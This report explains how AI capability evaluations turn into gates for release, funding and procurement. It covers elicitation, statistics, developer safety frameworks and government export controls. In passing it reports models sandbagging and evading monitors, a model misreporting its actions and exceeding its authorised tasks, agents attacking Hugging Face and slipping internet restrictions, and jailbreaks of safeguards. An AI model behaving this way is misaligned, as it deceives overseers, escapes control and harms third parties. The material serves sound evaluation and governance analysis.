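# How AI capability evaluations become conditions for release, funding and procurement

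## What capability evaluations are and how a result becomes a gate

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, record its answers or actions, and score them. Researchers built the early tests to compare their methods with one another. The scores now reach many more people, most of whom had no part in producing them. A developer may consult a score before releasing a model, a government before deciding whether the model is a concern, an investor before valuing the company, and a purchasing office before signing a contract.

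The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. FrontierMath, for example, has around 300 problems in 23 categories (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*), and more than 60 expert mathematicians worked on it. The model submits an answer, a program checks it, and the score is the share of problems the model gets right.

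A dangerous-capability test measures an ability that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models for the British government, built one called "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The test is built much like a benchmark, with tasks, a scoring rule and higher scores for more capable models, but people react differently to a high score.

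A safeguard test measures the protections around a model's abilities rather than the abilities themselves. AISI (2024) ran such tests on leading models by trying "jailbreaks", which are attempts by a user to get past the safeguards and extract harmful output. Safeguard tests are easily confused with tests of ability. If a model can attack a network but reliably refuses to, an evaluator who leaves the refusals switched on will wrongly record that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may therefore need versions of a model without safety training, even where the public gets only a monitored service.

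### From the model to the decision

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure for danger testing in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for that harm, try to get the model to do them and, if it can, trigger an action such as holding back the release. In practice there are a few more steps, and several parties control them.

An evaluation starts with a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The developer chooses which version of the model to hand over. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the earlier one finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The model's public name doesn't show which checkpoint a score belongs to.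 A third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims, can write its own harness but often depends on someone else's servers to run the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

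The next part is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training and computing time. Whoever runs the test controls elicitation, within the limits of their budget and access, and it can greatly affect the result. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) so results stay comparable from year to year. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI lifted the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

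McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five outside cybersecurity, they set token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they told the model whether each submission was right, and in the other they only acknowledged it. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the cyber tests, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets. A small fixed budget may therefore understate new models by more than old ones, which is a problem for a test meant to catch new dangers. The feedback condition is realistic for hacking, since an attacker finds out whether a break-in worked, but it is generous for work such as open mathematics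 problems, where there may be nobody who can check the answer.

Too much tuning also distorts the result. An evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same items that produce the final score will overstate what the model can do elsewhere. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70–80% of the items and hold back the remaining 20–30% until the final run. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation details can be treated only as a claim about a testing configuration.

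The evaluator then turns the runs into a score, which depends on the scoring rule. In its first ten attempts at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack three times. An evaluator could defend a score of 69%, the average share of steps completed, or 30%, the share of attempts that finished the attack.

Someone then draws a claim about capability from the score. AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Low scores are harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if anyone able to do the real harm could also do the proxy task. Mythos Preview's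 first checkpoint failed a second AISI simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at industrial attacks. The newer checkpoint finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

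The last two links are the threshold, which is the level of measured capability at which a decision changes, and the decision itself. Developers set thresholds for their own releases; legislators, regulators and buyers can set others. Whoever releases the model, funds the company or signs the purchase order makes the decision, and can read an accurate result and proceed anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this as one of the ways evaluation fails, along with missing the capability or misjudging its significance. A developer that tests its own model before release controls every link in the chain. If it brings in AISI, AISI takes over the harness, the elicitation and the scoring, but the developer still picks the checkpoint.

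### Gates and the pressure they put on scores

A gate is a rule or settled practice that makes a model's release, funding or purchase depend on an evaluation result. Laws and contracts create binding gates. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, read the EU AI Act as creating one because it requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. A buyer can also create one by writing a minimum score into a contract.

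Habit and reputation create informal gates. No statute requires investors or customers to look at a leaderboard, but Branford and Kraft describe how the laboratories at the top gain downloads, citations and public trust. Official guidance can reinforce these habits even when it is not binding. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with voluntary practices that it hopes will inform purchasing decisions, among other things. An informal gate may have no written threshold, which makes it difficult for a developer that doesn't pass to know what it missed or by how much.

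Gates also differ in which way they swing. A high score opens an opening gate: the investor invests, the agency buys. A high score closes a closing gate, as when a dangerous ability triggers restrictions on release. An opening gate therefore makes an inflated score profitable. Branford and Kraft recount the case of Llama 4, where Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. (Training on the test items, or contamination, is another route to the same end.)

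When a high score can block approval, a developer benefits from a low one, which also takes less work to produce. The tester can set a small token budget, use a basic harness and allow only one attempt. Each choice can have an innocent reason, such as cost, so an outsider who sees only the score will struggle to tell whether it was kept low on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart warn that weak elicitation produces false negatives, though they offer no evidence that any developer has deliberately used it. They also suggest that a model could strategically underperform on its own.

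A developer can face pressure to report both a high score and a low score for the same model. Finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in, so a high cyber score that attracts a security company may also trigger restrictions. The developer could then truthfully quote a higher score from a high-budget test to customers and a lower score from a low-budget test in its safety documents.

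Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. Using an AI evaluation as a gate can distort its results upward or downward, depending on the gate.

### Three attempts in ten

Even a genuine score can leave it unclear whether a gate applies. Suppose a regulator required restrictions on any model able to finish The Last Ones at least half the time, a threshold AISI did not attach to its result. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts, or 30%, so it appears to fall below the threshold.

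But ten attempts are so few that a model with a true success rate of 50% would complete three or fewer about 17% of the time by chance. The standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide in practice and prefer an approximation, the Wilson interval, which runs from about 11% to 60% here and also includes 50%.

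Whether the model meets the threshold depends on who bears the burden of proof. *AgentAssay* (2026), which concerns the testing of software agents, uses a rule that passes an agent only if the lower end of the interval reaches the threshold. That suits an opening gate because it protects a buyer from an agent that scored well by luck. On a closing gate, the same rule is permissive. The regulator could restrict Mythos Preview only after proving that its success rate was at least 50%, and the lower end of its interval is only 7%. A cautious regulator would instead require the upper end to fall below 50% before an unrestricted release. The upper end is 65%, so the regulator would treat the threshold as met.

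With ten attempts, any result from two to eight completions leaves a 50% threshold undecided in this sense. That includes the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10, which has an exact interval of about 26% to 88%. More attempts would narrow the interval. Nine completions in thirty, the same 30%, would bring the upper end just under 50%. But AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so repetition costs money, and it would only show how often the model completes this simulated network under this protocol. AISI expected performance to keep rising with a larger token budget, while real networks with active defenders would be harder.

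Wrongly passing the model gives people an automated way to carry out intrusions they could not have managed themselves. Attackers can also retry. At a true success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one complete takeover, so a single-attempt threshold of 50% may be too lax. Wrongly blocking the model loses the developer sales and denies defenders a useful tool. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

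The same test result can justify blocking a model or letting it through, depending on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. Bowyer and colleagues give a simple Bayesian formula that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. By that formula, after 3 completions in 10, the probability that the true rate exceeds 50% is about 11%. If wrongly passing the model would do nine times as much damage as wrongly blocking it, the regulator should block whenever that probability is above 10%, so it should block this model. If the damage is only four times as great, the cut-off rises to 20% and the regulator should let the model through. A developer would probably arrive at a lower ratio than the public would, because it bears the lost sales in full while most of the harm from a break-in falls on other people.

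## How developers use evaluations to decide their own releases

AI developers usually set the thresholds for their own releases, even though they would lose sales if a release were held back. The leading developers explain how they set them in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on what dangerous abilities to look for in a model and what to do if they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework voluntary and deals with legal requirements, such as those of California's frontier AI law, in separate documents.

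The frameworks have roughly the same parts: a category of risk, a threshold within it, tests used as proxies for the real danger, the safeguards a developer needs once a model reaches the threshold, and a person or committee who decides whether to go ahead.

### From risk category to decision

Developers don't agree on which risks to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also covers biological and chemical weapons and automated research, along with sabotage by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals nobody intended. But its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so a model that OpenAI has to restrict because of its hacking skill might cross none of Anthropic's thresholds.

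OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category. A High model would significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical one would create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In biology, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making known threats than the tools of 2021 did. Anthropic uses a similar fixed baseline for novel weapons, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, every dangerous release by a competitor would make the next model's contribution look smaller.

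Some thresholds are very hard to define precisely. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also count if it plausibly came from automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

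OpenAI tests its models in up to two rounds. Automated tests come first, and for each one the company sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, give it the best available tools and treat the result as a lower bound on its ability. Deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or assessments by outside experts, can follow. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores along with other evidence. If the automated scores stay low, the group may decide against deeper studies, so a flaw in the automated tests can prevent those studies from taking place.

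Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance in October 2024. It argued that they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Its staff then had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. They can adopt better tests as they appear, but outsiders can't know in advance which result would hold back a model. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds had become harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A review of the policy's first year had also found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic thought these tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

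OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. For its lower chemical and biological threshold, Anthropic uses a package of safeguards called ASL-3, which includes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it.

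OpenAI and Anthropic give no one outside their own governance a vote on releases. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide together. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint directors.

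Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A November 2026 overview in Business Standard describes a mix of model evaluations and risk assessments, and notes that all three companies still do much of their testing in-house.

### When a competitor does less

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are weaker than they look. The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when another dangerous model is already widely available, because a second one then adds less to the total.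 Staying more protective than the other developer is also easy if that developer has hardly any protections. Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3 divided this commitment into measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other developers do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive, and argued that the original had clearly been presented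 as unconditional.

Anthropic replies that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It clarified in April 2026 that it can pause whenever it sees fit, and it now writes that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, but neither statement commits it to a pause.

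The remaining pledge to delay covers only models past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only in two cases. The first is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor, where the old pledge would have constrained Anthropic most and put it at the greatest disadvantage. The policy adds two requirements for that case if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other models pose the danger anyway. The board and the trust must both approve, and the risk report must discuss how Anthropic's competitors compare.

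Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone can achieve little. But the company also judges how careless its competitors are, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are careless.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. Over a few days in early August, internal tests of Astra, a model still in development, showed a large advance in hacking ability. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. This is the cautious way to run a closing gate, since it treats an inconclusive result as a warning.

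By 1 September the company had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws during the test. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

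OpenAI had to use judgement to classify these results as Critical, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI described attacks on a browser, a browser engine and an operating system. It chose the classification that went against its own commercial interest.

OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but did not state in its announcement what refusal rate would have been too low to release the model.

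It's debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for a halt once a model reaches Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it paused some training for two weeks after a security incident, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it declared the current version Critical. OpenAI says it restarted the run only once new safety and security requirements were in place. A critic could answer that a developer can end a halt whenever it chooses if it both writes the requirements and decides when it has met them.

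OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Selected organisations got the model first, with paying users and outside developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, and accepts that its safeguards will sometimes block legitimate defensive work.

Outsiders can check parts of this. The maintainers of the affected software can confirm that the two new flaws exist, but they can't tell how much help Astra had in finding them. Ordinary customers can't reproduce the capability results, because OpenAI measured Astra under the looser restrictions it grants approved cyber defenders. But OpenAI promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's capabilities.

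A low score from Astra would be harder to trust than its high scores, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. This finding comes from tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so it is evidence that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it does. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers who face this problem should either find a method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's true ability.

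### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower of two thresholds in the same category, but not CB-2. Under Anthropic's definitions, CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred.

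Evaluators can measure whether a model answers expert questions or helps people with laboratory work, but they cannot safely test for CB-2 directly, because that would mean giving a capable team millions of dollars and seeing whether it produced a new pandemic agent. Deciding that a model falls short of CB-2 therefore depends mostly on judging what partial tests show and how much the missing specialist would contribute. Anthropic also revised the definition in May 2026 to fit the threat better, so judgements made under the old and new wordings are not directly comparable.

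Whether a model is classed as CB-1 or CB-2 matters less than the labels suggest. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections at CB-1, and at CB-2 it plans protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early. Its recommendations for the industry change more, and at CB-2 would probably include security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND. If Anthropic has wrongly placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, its protections may not cover some dangerous uses, but under version 3 it would not have broken a promise to withhold the model.

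Outsiders who want to check Anthropic's decisions depend largely on what it publishes. The company issues risk reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. A disputed finding on biological weapons doesn't make a review compulsory, although the trust can request one, which may be private.

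### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some of them it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

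These tests measured what the model tends to do. No category in the Preparedness Framework has a threshold for dishonesty, but evidence of it can still block a release under the framework's safeguard requirements. OpenAI requires an argument that a model with High or Critical capability won't cause severe harm of its own accord. One way to make that argument is to show that the model follows instructions and stays within its limits. A new version can fail on this even if it is no better at hacking than the last one.

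Jain's published remarks include neither the scores nor the level they had to reach, and outsiders can't test a model that OpenAI hasn't released. The best evidence that the release condition had some force is that OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its developer conference, on the same day that Anthropic released a new model. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that training of OpenAI's most advanced models was already on hold after an agent got around internet restrictions, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop new releases without external safety checks. The decision stopped the product, but OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so development could continue.

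### Risks before release

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and switching it off doesn't remove that risk. Employees can misuse it in secret. A misaligned model in internal use might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. METR considers tests before release necessary but insufficient, and asks developers to at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

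In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cyber evaluation. The harm occurred during a test meant to measure the danger, and no public release was involved.

METR's objection applies less to OpenAI's framework than to a pure release gate. The 2025 text already required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability, and safeguards during development for a Critical one. The attack still exposed gaps. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which is estimated to need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't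 establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. This is close to the earlier gate that METR wanted, though OpenAI still runs it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But someone or something must notice a problem before that instruction is given, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

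For internal models, Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Its risk reports cover those whose misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it determines between reports that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model is already in use by then, so the analysis can inform the public but can't be a condition for starting that use.

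### Results with and without safeguards

A single safety score can also hide whether a model lacks dangerous abilities or has them but is restrained by safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Its survey of models at the time found that OpenAI had done this for its o1 model, while Anthropic had reported only abilities and Google had reported only results with safeguards on.

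In one case study, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would not have distinguished these two models, and a refusal test alone would have grouped o1 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also complied with fewer than 15% but scored only 45% on the chemistry questions. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the chemistry questions had to be harmless enough not to trigger them. All of these models are now old, but their age doesn't affect the comparison.

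Under the companies' current frameworks, OpenAI's staff prepare one internal report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and Anthropic's risk reports must cover both a model's abilities and how well its protections work. Both companies reserve the right to redact what they publish.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and refused 91.5% of requests in the jailbreak tests. These results don't imply that an attacker would succeed 8.5% of the time, because the two tests used different tasks. Retries would also raise an attacker's chances, while the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI uses in addition to refusals would lower them. A more useful test would give determined attackers the model with all its safeguards and count how many of the ExploitBench exploits they could get it to build.

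## How governments tie release to test results

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how test results affect their releases. A government can take over part of that decision by making the result a legal condition for release, or it can require developers only to publish their results or file documents before launch. Most rules now in force require only publication or filing. In June 2026 the United States announced a voluntary test for the most capable models, and ten days later it issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

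### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to test their models. Federal testing has depended on agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that the government renamed CAISSI in the autumn. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the department announced new agreements on 5 May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials at the time wanted the government to see new models first but did not want it to have the power to block them.

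President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed four weeks later, follows that idea. Section 3 of the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains all the steps that concern releases.

The process starts with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop it and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how far its model is from the threshold.

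Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports tend to describe this period as the 30 days before public release, but the public may wait longer. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The purpose is to let organisations that run critical infrastructure repair their systems while few other people have the model.

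The order doesn't say what happens if the government finds a problem. A high benchmark score brings a model into the review, but no score in the review blocks its release. For a developer that takes part, a high benchmark score delays release by about a month.

A developer in a hurry to release a model would prefer a low score, but it can't easily tune the model for a test it can't see. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding the test's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, because they have security clearances and don't depend on developers' money. It also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

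Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. But the disclaimer covers only that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

### The August framework

The agencies also had to write a framework explaining how developers would take part. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the administration had decided to keep the framework private, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models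 remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

Outsiders know the framework's contents through unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those last two terms. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and fewer employees would have access. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

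The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The strongest argument for a review before release applies to these models, because a developer can't recall copies that people already have. Leaving them out matters little as long as the most capable models are closed, but it would matter a lot if an open model caught up.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form, rather than early versions. A late version is more likely to match what customers will receive, which matters because two checkpoints of one model got quite different scores in AISI's work on Mythos Preview. But testing late leaves the developer little time to fix anything, and its staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

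Companies that want to comply have had to work largely from memory. A second *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported that the White House did not let people scan or photograph the document at an early-August meeting. One source summed up the definition of a frontier model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. A voluntary review with a secret threshold and an unpublished procedure will mostly cover developers that already talk to the government.

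### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and well before the framework existed. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

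The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic, requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

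The department often sends these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The legal basis was also new. Most customers never receive a copy of a model, because they use it by sending requests to Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote access to software as an export. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

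The government's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The administration also claims that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee, in testimony covered by S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and argued that the law did not require them to.

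Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models and says that several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. According to Anthropic, all eight other models it tried could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concludes that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had been blocking as a precaution.

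Anthropic tested whether the reported findings needed a model as capable as Fable 5, while Lutnick was concerned about what hostile users might do with such a model once they could get past its safeguards. Even if Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, someone might use the same method to get something from Fable 5 that Haiku can't produce. Anthropic denies that the method achieved this. Outsiders would need to see Amazon's report and the government's evaluation to judge. In Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, several members of Congress asked for the factual basis within a week.

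More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found them "extraordinarily strong". Kessler had named CAISI as the source of the risk analysis, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the shutdown. The two views are compatible if the model is so dangerous that even strong safeguards leave too much risk. The only public version of CAISI's opinion is Anthropic's summary, which appeared in a post announcing that its product was back on sale.

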